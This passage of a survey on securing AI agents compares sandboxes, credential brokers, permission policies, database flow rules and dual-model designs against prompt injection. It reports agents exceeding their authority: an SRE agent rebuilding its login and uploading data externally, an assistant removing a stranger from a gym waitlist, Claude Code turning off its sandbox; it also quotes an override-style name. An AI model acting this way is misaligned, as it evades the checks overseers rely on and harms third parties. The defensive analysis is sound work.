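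| Design | Where the loop runs | Where the model's commands run | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its sandbox | User's computer | Restricted process on the same computer | A process outside the sandbox, for each command |
| Cowork, first version | Virtual machine | The same virtual machine | No component |
| Cowork, later version | User's computer | Virtual machine | The user and administrators, by sharing more folders or enabling connectors |
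| External sandbox | User's computer | Separate Linux sandbox | The user, who can edit the network rules during a session |

Anthropic has not settled on one arrangement for every purpose. Its guide for companies that deploy their own agents still puts the loop inside the sandbox and keeps the proxy and the keys outside.

### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, by two of the agent's engineers (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026), describes four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led Microsoft to redesign it.

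- During a test, the agent's temporary GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of its own control program, rebuilt the login procedure from it, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk.
- Asked to interpret a screenshot without a tool for reading images, the agent uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- The agent came across a credential in a customer's code and repeated it in its report on the investigation. It also stored the credential in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
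- The agent was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled one where shutting down had been safe.

In the original design, the loop, the model's code, the tools and the credentials shared one machine. The agent had instructions not to upload data to outside services, but the network didn't block uploads. Microsoft moved the reasoning, the policy checks and the handling of credentials to a separate runtime, and gave each agent a small virtual machine for running code. The agent can act freely inside that machine, but it can't read or change the control program, and the network outside blocks any connection Microsoft hasn't approved.

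Whether the model's code can reach the credentials and the rules seems to matter more than where the loop runs. The loop ran alongside the model's code in both the GitHub incident and Cowork's first version. But Microsoft's agent shared a filesystem with the program that issued its credentials, whereas Cowork kept the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine.

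Microsoft's broker is stricter than Deno's. Standard tools such as git (which developers use to share code) request a credential in the normal way and receive an opaque handle instead. According to Mehta and Agarwal, the handle works only once, during the tool call that requested it, and only for the approved destination and operation. If a request meets all four conditions, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential. A handle for one code repository therefore doesn't work for another repository on the same site, while Deno's placeholder works for any request to an approved host.

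None of this would have prevented the third incident, because the credential was part of the customer's code and reached the model as ordinary text. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool results before the model receives them. In the fourth incident, an agent made a bad decision that it had the authority to carry out, with no stolen credential or forbidden connection involved. For now, a person has to approve every change to a live system.

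Mehta and Agarwal give no measurements, such as how many harmful actions the new design has blocked or how much useful work it prevents. The four incidents show that the old design was unsafe, and the new one would have stopped the first two, but it is much less clear how well it works in practice. Microsoft has already had to close one gap that let the agent perform a blocked action through a different tool.

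Microsoft's product documentation also describes looser arrangements than the article does. The Microsoft page on network settings lists "unrestricted" as the default, though it recommends a stricter mode for production and may describe an earlier version. The Microsoft security overview calls credential theft "structurally impossible", and in one place it says the proxy attaches the credentials so that tools never handle them. In another place, it says a separate service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process, where code could presumably read it. The overview also says that if the agent's own identity lacks permission for an operation, the user can make an exception and approve running it with theirs.

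### What a hijacked agent can still do

A broker would have made the phishing exercise at Anthropic largely pointless, because the credentials file would have contained nothing worth stealing. A stolen key works from any computer until someone revokes it, but an attacker who takes over an agent behind a broker has to go through the broker, and can usually do so only while the agent is running.

Within those limits, the attacker can do whatever the broker allows. *Aegis OS* gives the example of a GitHub key that works only on GitHub's API. A hijacked agent can use the key to read a company's private code and then publish it as a gist, a public page for sharing snippets, because gists are on the same host. A rule confining the agent to the company's own repositories prevents this only if the proxy works out where each address leads before checking it, because an address can begin with the approved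 path and then step back out of it to the page for creating gists. Even then, an agent with permission to comment on a bug report can paste a secret into the comment.

Keys with narrower permissions limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a broker of about 160 lines of code that blocked four kinds of attack, including token theft, but a fully hijacked agent could still use the permissions it had been given.

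A broker also does not protect data that the agent has already read. Even if the email assistant described earlier kept its mail password in a broker, the attacker's message could still make it forward the user's password-reset emails. Sending mail is part of the assistant's job, so the broker would add the password to the request to the correct mail server, and the attacker would not need to know it.

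The broker is itself an attractive target because it holds many keys and has to accept requests from an agent that may be hijacked. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in the only proxy they could reach. If that proxy had also held credentials, the flaw might have exposed those credentials too.

### What security staff can see

Cowork's virtual machine hides the agent's activity from a company's monitoring software. Anthropic accepts that exporting event logs afterwards does not replace live monitoring, and it advises other developers to expect security teams to raise this issue early on.

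A broker restores some of this visibility, because every request passes through it. Deno records each command and web request, and Willison's external sandbox shows the user a log of network requests. Azure SRE Agent's telemetry covers the address, type, duration and result of every outbound call. Those details would reveal an upload to an unfamiliar text-recognition service, but not a customer's password in a comment on a bug report, because they don't include the comment's text.

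## Permissions on tool calls and data stores

A hijacked agent behind a credential broker can still do whatever its credentials allow. The people running the agent can limit this by setting permissions on each tool call, on the data store the call reaches, or on both.

### The confused deputy

David C's description of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" goes back to an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) that let any customer name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as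 the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would give it another for the output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

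Like the compiler, agents often hold one person's permissions while acting on text from somebody else. The same fault can also cause harm when nobody tricks the agent. In August 2026, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the assistant used a flaw in the gym's system to book classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the system let one customer cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) adds that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not undo it.

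The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, uses the case to distinguish a sandbox escape from a failure to limit authority (2026). The agent had legitimate access to the booking system, so a stronger sandbox would have made no difference. Its permissions limited which endpoint it could call (an endpoint is an address where a service offers one function), but not whose reservation it could cancel there. In Hardy's terms, the gym's server was the deputy, because it had the power to cancel anyone's place and used it for a customer who had no right to ask.

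### Whose authority the agent is using

CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) divides a permission into four elements. The principal is whoever is acting, the action is what they want to do, the resource is the target of that action, and the conditions cover everything else, such as the time or the amount of money. The table applies these elements to a rule the gym could have used and to CoSAI's own example, an agent that processes invoices.

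| Element | Cancelling a gym place | Paying an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The agent, for one named member | The invoice agent, for an accounts-payable analyst |
| Action | Cancel | Create a payment |
| Resource | A place held by that member | The company's payment service |
| Conditions | The class has not started | At most 5,000, to an approved supplier, with a risk score under 70 |

CoSAI distinguishes an agent's own rights from those it exercises on someone's behalf, and recommends credentials that name both the agent and the user. A service can then apply the limits on each and record who acted for whom. Hardy's compiler had no way to indicate whom it was acting for.

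CoSAI advises against having an agent pass along the user's own login token, because the receiving service cannot tell a forwarded token from one the sender obtained legitimately. The agent should instead exchange the user's token for a new one that covers only the operation it needs. If it then passes part of the job to a second agent, that agent should get the same rights or fewer. Suppose an analyst's session lets the invoice agent view invoices and propose payments for certain cost centres. A second agent that looks up exchange rates needs neither right. If the analyst's permission ends, every permission derived from it should end too.

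Allowing delegation only to narrow permissions rules out some convenient features. Azure SRE Agent, for example, can run an operation with the user's permissions when its own are insufficient, which widens its access, although a person has to approve it. CoSAI also recommends refusing an agent access if the receiving service can't express the narrower right, and many existing services probably can't. CoSAI gives no measurements of how well its recommendations work. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, still counts delegated authority among the complex long-term questions for highly autonomous agents.

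Even perfect delegation would not protect the email assistant described earlier. The planted message contains an instruction to forward the user's own mail, and the assistant would do so using rights the user delegated to it. The principal and the resource are therefore both correct, and the request is wrong only because it is unrelated to the user's task.

### Progent's rules for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, make permissions depend on the task. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under certain conditions. The conditions apply to the call's arguments, the values that the agent passes to the tool. They can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. This rule allows Slack messages to one person:

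```
allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }
```

Suppose Alice's agent has read her recent email and now calls `send_slack_msg` to send her the summary, with `to` set to `alice`. Progent finds the rules for that tool, checks any forbidding rules first, and evaluates the conditions using the call's arguments. The condition for allowing the call is true, so the call goes ahead unchanged.

One of the emails also contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent requests `send_email` with `to` set to `eve@evil.com`. Progent refuses every call that no rule allows, and no rule covers `send_email`. Progent would also refuse a Slack message to Eve, because the condition would be false. The check is ordinary code and uses no language model, so an attacker cannot override it with written instructions.

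The difficulty is in getting the right rules. Nobody can write them by hand for every request a user might make, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads any outside text. That is enough if the request makes clear what the agent will need. In Shi and colleagues' running example it doesn't, because Alice asks the agent to carry out whatever is on a to-do list in her email. The rules have to change as the agent learns more:

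| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change to the rules | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Allow a search for that one email | Starts with this rule |
| The list asks for a summary of recent mail, sent by Slack | Also allow reading mail, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Requires approval |
| Alice's Slack name is `alice` | Restrict Slack messages to `alice` | Applies the change automatically |
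| A planted instruction to forward the inbox | None, or allow `send_email` if the model is fooled | Requires approval for any new permission |

A model proposes these changes too, and it may already have read the attacker's text. Progent reduces this risk by first asking the model whether the latest tool call could justify a change, without showing it the call's result. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and writes new rules. Progent then compares the new rules with the old using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions.

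The set *A(P)* contains every tool call that policy *P* allows, meaning every call that meets the conditions of at least one allowing rule and of no forbidding rule. When a new policy *P′* is proposed, the solver looks for a call that is in *A(P′)* but not in *A(P)*. If there is none, then *A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*, and the change takes effect at once. If there is one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

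The guarantee does not ensure that a narrower rule names the right recipient. After the second row of the table, the agent can send Slack messages to anyone. If an attacker controlled the result of the Slack lookup, the model might restrict messages to the attacker's account instead of Alice's, and the solver would accept this as a narrowing. The attacker would gain no permission the agent lacked, but the rule meant to protect Alice would now direct her summary to the attacker.

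Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent and five attack templates, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The share of tasks completed stayed about the same. Most attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Handwritten rules stopped those attacks too.

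In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low figures therefore came from the model writing good rules, not from monotonic confinement. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules, without updates, cut attack success to 2.5%. A careful human reviewer brought it to zero, though the experiment assumed the reviewer would never allow unrestricted money transfers or add a malicious address to a list of recipients.

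The figures are from older models and mostly from attacks written without Progent in mind. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, was much harder to attack even without Progent, which reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that try to make the agent prefer one legitimate hotel over another, because Progent can't distinguish them from normal use. They also tried three attacks on the model that writes Progent's rules, and these raised attack success only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues have since tested Progent independently.

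### Adding Progent to an existing agent

Developers can build Progent into an agent with a few lines of code. Users who cannot change the agent can run Progent as a proxy. They route the agent's connections to its model and MCP servers through the proxy, which checks tool calls. When Shi and colleagues used the proxy with OpenHands, a coding agent, the attack success rate fell to around 1%, as it did with two frameworks whose code they changed.

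Progent's proxy does not cover tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never pass through it. The sandbox in Codex covers the built-in shell but not the MCP tools. Someone who combined the two approaches might cover both kinds of tool, but would have to check each tool to be sure.

Progent also relies on tools doing what their names suggest. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a file-writing tool that also sends the file's size to a metrics service, which its description doesn't mention. A rule could limit which files the tool writes, but every permitted call would still send the size. They propose analysing the tool's code for such effects in advance and putting a small sandbox around each operation inside it, so that a policy can restrict the effects as well as the arguments.

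*Progent* excludes from its scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and attacks on what the agent tells the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that hostile text in a tool result could lead the model that updates the rules to relax them. The solver identifies any such relaxation, but this only helps if somebody then refuses it.

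### Conseca's rules from trusted context

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) avoids that problem by never showing untrusted text to the model that writes the rules. The system, Conseca, writes one policy for each task from the user's request and whatever context the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, the trusted context included the names of files and folders, the user's email addresses and the date, but not the contents of any email. The agent itself can read everything. As in Progent, ordinary code checks each action.

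For a request to answer urgent work emails, Conseca allowed the agent to send email only from Alice's account, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbade deleting any email. Each rule came with a short explanation that a user or auditor could read. The explanation for the deletion rule was that the task did not involve deleting anything.

The example also shows how easily a rule can be slightly wrong. The rule checks the recipient by searching for a pattern that ends in `@work.com`, but it does not require the address to end there, so an address at `work.com.example.net`, which somebody else could own, would also match. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such patterns are complicated and suggest a simpler language for the conditions.

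They tested the prototype on 20 office tasks that they had written themselves, using Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five runs | Refused inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| No changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column comes from a test with one planted email containing an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security problems to a colleague. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to carry out the requests in the urgent emails. This small test is much weaker evidence than Progent's benchmark results.

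Conseca is weak on tasks where the right permissions depend on data the agent hasn't read yet, which Progent's updates are meant to handle. If a user asks the agent to carry out the requests in a manager's email, the model writing Conseca's policy can't read the email, so the policy will be too strict or too loose. Progent can use the email's contents to update its policy, but this lets the email's author influence the proposed rules. For a fixed job such as sorting mail, Conseca's approach seems safer, and Progent can do much the same with updates turned off.

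Developers also have to choose carefully what counts as trusted. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction. A file name can be too, and an attacker might choose one by sending an attachment that the user saves.

### Rules inside the data store

Rules on a tool's arguments work best when the arguments are few and simple. A database tool often has a single argument, an SQL query, and many different queries can return the same data. The database can restrict the result more effectively because it determines which rows the query touches.

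The simplest restriction is a read-only role, an account that can query data but not change it. Anthropic says that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to live systems. The role prevents sabotage, but the agent can still read any table the account can access and send the contents elsewhere.

Row-level rules limit which rows an account can read or change. The database adds a condition to every query, such as requiring the customer number on the row to match the current user's. If the gym's database had applied such a rule to cancellations, the assistant's request would have found no matching reservation to cancel. These rules work only if the user's delegated identity reaches the database. If an agent logs in with one shared account for all its users, every query appears to come from the same principal, so the rule can't distinguish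 one user from another.

Some data is harmless in one combination and private in another, and row-level rules cannot express that. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, December 2025) proposes that databases enforce data flow policies, which depend on which stored rows contribute to each row of the answer. An administrator sets the policy once, and it applies to every agent's queries. The early version of the system is called FlowGuard.

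One of their policies protects people in published statistics. If the person asking is a member of the public, every row of the answer has to combine data from at least three people. Suppose a city's agent answers questions about a table of five residents, and a member of the public asks for the average income in each district:

```
SELECT district, AVG(income) FROM residents GROUP BY district
```

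Before the query runs, FlowGuard rewrites it to also count the distinct residents in each district, look up the asker's role, and remove any row that breaks the policy.

| District | Residents | Average income | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 40,000 | Yes |
| South | 1 | 90,000 | No |

South has only one resident, so its average would have revealed that person's income. The agent never receives that average, so neither a planted instruction nor a persuasive user can get the agent to disclose it. A row-level rule could have withheld it only by hiding the resident from every query, including a citywide average, where including the income would be harmless.

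Summers and colleagues apply the same mechanism to prompt injection. In their example, a merchant's description of a matcha tea contains an instruction to delete the table of users, and an agent reads it while summarising products. If the database marks every new row as unsanitised until it has been checked, a policy can remove any row of an answer that draws on unsanitised data. The protection therefore depends on how well the check detects attacks. They suggest having a user approve the data or searching it for text patterns, but a pattern search would miss most ways of phrasing an attack.

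Policies can also govern changes to data. A policy might allow a new customer's status to change from "created" to "verified" but not back, and the database would not update any row where the change would break that rule.

The experiments so far measured only speed. On queries from a standard database benchmark, with a single policy, FlowGuard added almost no time in most cases and occasionally made a query faster. Methods that first record the origin of every row had at least ten times as much overhead. An organisation might need thousands of policies at once, however. Summers and colleagues did not test FlowGuard with an agent or against an attacker. It also cannot control data once it leaves the database, for instance when the agent puts it in an email.

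### What happens after a refusal

By default, Progent returns an error that states which condition failed and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This works well in Alice's case, since the agent gives up on the forwarded inbox and sends her the summary. A rule can also stop the agent or refer the decision to the user. Conseca returns its written explanation for the rule, and its prototype abandons the task after ten failures in a row. Some of those failures prevented useful work. The agent tended to create an empty file before writing to it, the policy did not allow this unnecessary step, and the agent could not find another way to proceed.

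Denied access can be harder to notice in a database query. FlowGuard can either cancel the whole query or drop only the forbidden rows, and the shortened result may look complete. With those rows missing, an agent asked which district is richest would answer North, although the correct answer is South. Dropping rows lets the agent keep working, but an error would be better for questions like this one.

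Explaining a refusal also gives a determined agent information it can use to get around the restriction. CoSAI describes a case in which Claude Code ran a program from a list of forbidden ones by using a different file path. When the sandbox blocked that path, the agent turned the sandbox off. A policy that refuses everything it does not explicitly allow, like Progent's, is much harder to get around by renaming things, but the agent should still have no way to edit the policy or turn off the checks. CoSAI recommends alerting staff to repeated refusals and keeping the records where the agent cannot change them, because staff would otherwise get no warning that something is testing the boundary.

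### Human approval and approval fatigue

When a permission check blocks a tool call, the system often asks a person whether to allow it. Claude Code originally asked before every file change, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and within weeks some were paying less attention to them. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* raises a second problem, that users may not understand a command's consequences even if they read it.

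Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, makes this point about a newer approval rate of 97%. A test Anthropic ran at about the same time is better evidence of how carefully people review commands. According to the website Hyrax, testers who reviewed commands by hand blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, and the share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so people do seem to exercise judgement when asked to approve a whole piece of work.

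One response is to ask users for permission less often. After Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox where it could work without asking, permission requests fell by 84%. Progent asks only about rule changes that expand the agent's permissions, which were 6% of the rule changes in the AgentDojo tests. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off course. Anthropic doubts that this approach will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

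Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sandbox needs configuring for each new capability, and that some users preferred to switch off all permission requests, which is unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is meant for these users. A second model, a classifier, reviews each action and looks for destructive ones such as mass deletion of files, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans.

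Anthropic reports that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. That figure comes from just 52 real examples, according to the blog gu-log (2026). The blog also relays that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. In the August test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. Outside critics such as Resilient Cyber object that roughly one in six dangerous actions would still get through.

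The results are good evidence for replacing a tired reviewer with a classifier. They are little evidence for replacing a fixed rule with one, because Anthropic compared the classifier with people, and a fixed rule blocks a forbidden action every time. The classifier is more useful where nobody could have written the rule in advance. A rule can require a person to approve payments above a set amount or changes to a live system, and these requests may be rare enough for that person to read them properly.

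### Permitted calls that leak data together

All of these checks can approve every step of a leak. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks a coding agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key, so publishing the project makes the key public, even though nobody attacked the agent and it did only what the user asked. The researchers found that this can happen with Claude Haiku 4.5.

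A Progent policy for the first request would allow copying the file, and a policy for the second would allow publishing the project. A person asked to approve either step would probably do so. Adam and colleagues point out that a fixed rule could prevent the leak only through a blanket restriction that users would soon disable, such as cutting off the network.

The same thing can happen inside the database. The member of the public who was refused South's average can ask for the average income of all five residents, which is 50,000, and for the number of residents in the city and in North. Every answer covers at least three people, so FlowGuard allows it. The five incomes add up to 250,000 and North's four to 160,000, so the one person in South earns 90,000. Summers and colleagues recognise that a series of acceptable queries can break a policy, but leave the problem for future research.

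Tsai and Bagdasarian want policies to cover whole sequences of actions, so that an agent could send one email but not flood an inbox. They expect this to be hard because a sequence can be any length, and whether an action is acceptable may depend on something many steps earlier. CoSAI warns that two agents can also divide a sequence between them, with each making only calls that its own permissions allow. In the GitHub case, a monitor could have blocked the project's publication only if it had recorded that one of the files came from a private source.

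## Using one model to plan and another to read untrusted data

Permission rules check a tool call after the model has chosen it, and by then the model may have read an attacker's text. Another way to protect an agent is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls and have a second model with no tools read it.

### Willison's dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this arrangement seven months after he named prompt injection. It has three parts:

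- The planning model takes the user's request and chooses tool calls. It never reads untrusted text.
- The quarantined model reads the untrusted text. It has no tools, and the rest of the system treats everything it writes as possibly hostile.
- The controller is ordinary code that runs the tools and passes text around. It gives each piece of untrusted text a name, and the planning model works only with the names.

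Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise Julia's latest email and send the summary to the user's manager.

| Step | What the planning model receives | What the quarantined model receives | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Nothing | Fetches the email when the planning model asks for it, and stores it as `$VAR1` |
| 2 | The name `$VAR1` | The email's text, with an instruction to summarise it | Stores the summary as `$VAR2` |
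| 3 | The name `$VAR2` | Nothing | Puts the summary in a message and sends it to the manager |

The manager's address comes from the user's own contacts, so nothing in the email can change it. If the email contains a planted instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write text. That text goes into `$VAR2`, which the planning model never reads. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which defines the pattern formally, concludes that an injection can't add a tool call.

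This holds only if the quarantined model's free text never reaches the planning model, even after another model has rewritten it. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, uses the name "dual-LLM" for a looser design in which the planning model reads a summary of each tool result. The quarantined model is instructed to copy only plain facts, such as file names and numbers, word for word. But an attacker who hijacks it can use the summary to pass instructions to the planning model, which has tools. The looser design may make attacks harder, but it doesn't rule them out.

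Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if even one programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planning model.

### Passing data by name

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a precise version of the controller as part of a system called FIDES. They call it a variable-passing planner, although it is ordinary code and not a model. In simplified form:

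```
 1  receive a message m
 2  if m is the user's request:
 3      add m to the history
 4      query the planning model
 5  if m is a tool result:
 6      create a new variable name x
 7      add x to the history
 8      store the result in memory under x
 9      query the planning model
10  if m is a tool call:
11      add m to the history
12      replace variable names in its arguments with their values
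13      run the tool
14  if m is the final answer:
15      add m to the history and stop
```

The code keeps a history and a memory between messages. The history is everything the planning model receives when queried, and the memory is a table of variable names and values that the planning model does not receive.

In Julia's case, lines 2–4 put the user's full request in the history, because the design treats the user as trusted. The planning model replies with a call to the email tool, and lines 10–13 run that call. The tool returns the email's text, and line 6 creates a name for it, such as `email_1`. Line 7 adds only that name to the history, and line 8 puts the text in memory.

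The planning model next requests a summary of `email_1`. FIDES treats the quarantined model as a tool, so lines 10–13 handle this request too. Line 12 replaces the name with the email's text before the request reaches the quarantined model, and the returned summary gets its own name, `summary_1`. The planning model then calls the mail tool with the manager's address and `summary_1` as the body.

Lines 11 and 12 must run in that order so that the history records each call before the code fills in the values. Otherwise, the planning model could read the email in the record of its own earlier calls. The final answer also contains only names. If the user should see the text a name stands for, the code can insert it afterwards without querying a model again.

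An ordinary agent differs only in lines 6–8, where it adds the tool result itself to the history. FIDES is less strict than this simplified version because it uses labels to decide which results to hide.

### Answers in a fixed format

The planning model could handle Julia's email without knowing anything about its contents. But if the user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one, it has to find out whether there is a request. If it reads the emails, it will be exposed to any instructions in them.

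Costa and colleagues solve this by letting the planning model ask a question and specify what form the answer must take:

1. The planning model fetches the emails and receives a variable name.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only yes or no.
3. It reads the answer, and stops if the answer is no.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into a second variable, which it does not read.
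5. It calls the calendar tool with that variable.

The software running the quarantined model enforces the format through constrained decoding, which prevents the model from generating anything that doesn't fit. If the format allows only yes or no, even a completely hijacked model can give only one of those two answers. If a format allows *n* different answers, one answer conveys at most log₂ *n* bits of information.

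| Format of the answer | Possible answers | Most that one answer can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three named tasks | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A date in the next year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| A name of up to 30 letters, digits and underscores | About 10⁵⁴ | 179 bits |
| Free text | Unlimited | Unlimited |

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) suggest a 30-character limit on function names that a coding agent takes from untrusted documentation. They think an injection is unlikely to survive strict enough formatting. Unlike a date, though, a 30-character name can still contain an instruction, such as `ignore_previous_instructions`, which has 28 characters. A yes-or-no answer gives a stronger guarantee because it has no room for an instruction.

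A fixed structure is also not enough if a field can contain any text. In *SPA* (2026), a recent system for agents that keep working across several requests, the quarantined model has to return an object that matches a predefined format. If it can't find the answer, it is instructed to return a value reserved for failure rather than invent one. Whether the planning model could safely read the object depends on what each field allows.

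Counting bits measures how much an attacker can communicate, which may have little to do with how much harm they can cause. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to check a Paris hotel's reviews and book a room if the rating is above 4. FIDES reduces the reviews to a yes or no, but someone who plants text in a review may still be able to turn a no into a yes, and the user then pays for the room.

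An attacker who controls the answers to ten yes-or-no questions can choose among up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that counts the bits in every answer the planning model reads and caps the total at β. A separate cap of σ bits covers signals such as a failed query or a refused call, because an attacker may be able to trigger those deliberately. *Trident* gives a computer-checked proof that, with the trusted inputs and the models' randomness held fixed, the attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) observable courses of action.

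Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so their results provide little evidence about how well fixed formats work in practice.

### Tasks that depend on the data

How much the planning model has to learn depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls, ending in one final response, completes it whatever the data turns out to be. Let *D* be the set of all states the user's data might be in, and let *S(d)* be the set of sequences that complete the task when the data is in state *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to every *S(d)*:

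⋂ *S(d)* ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*

Otherwise the task is data-dependent. The contents of a variable don't affect the classification. For example, sending `summary_1` to the manager is the same call whatever the summary says.

| Request | Type | What the planning model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Send my three newest emails to a colleague on Slack | Data-independent | Nothing |
| Summarise Julia's email and send it to my manager | Data-independent, with a quarantined model to write the summary | Nothing |
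| If Julia's email asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar | Data-dependent | One yes or no |
| Do what this email asks | Data-dependent | Potentially everything in the email |

Wang and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the agent's next action depends on what it finds. The share is 5% in the workspace environment but more than 40% in both banking and Slack. They think that benchmarks in general contain too few such tasks, which makes defences that work by ignoring outside text look more effective than they are. They judged 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed unable to handle these tasks.

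Strict separation breaks down when the user tells the agent to "do what this email asks", because whoever wrote the email then chooses the action. If the planning model gives the quarantined model a list of tasks to choose from, a short list will leave out many legitimate requests, and a list that includes payments and file deletion lets an attacker choose one of those. If the planning model reads the email itself, there is no separation left. *Trident* points out that a rule written in advance cannot reliably tell a planted request from a real one, since the user has asked the agent to follow the email and both requests are in it. FIDES fails a number of AgentDojo's banking tasks for this reason. The tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the payment or account change that follows.

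Many real requests are less open-ended. In *Trident*'s main example, Jane has forwarded a caterer's email about a company event, and the user asks the agent to deal with it and pay from the team account. The request specifies who sent the email, what it concerns and which account to use, but not what the caterer wants.

Here the agent can work from a rule template that an administrator wrote earlier, allowing one payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier on file. The email determines which supplier, but the account number comes from the company's records. An attacker who adds a false notice that the caterer's bank details have changed therefore can't change the account number, and can only redirect the payment to another of the three suppliers on file. The amount is harder to protect because it appears only in the email, so an attacker could inflate it up to the $5,000 limit.

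*Trident* tested the system on 45 tasks written to require reading untrusted data. Under attack, the system completed between 54% and 74% of them, depending on the model, and on average it completed more than CaMeL, Progent and FIDES. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the calls that the system referred for approval. The comparison probably favours this system, because the tasks were designed to study the problem it was built to solve.

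### Six design patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list the dual-model pattern as one of six patterns. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to one of a fixed set of actions and never reads the result | Requests nobody anticipated, and any use of the results | Very little through outside data |
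| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading anything | Changing the plan in the light of what it reads | The arguments of the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Free-form comparison between documents | The answer about the attacker's own document |
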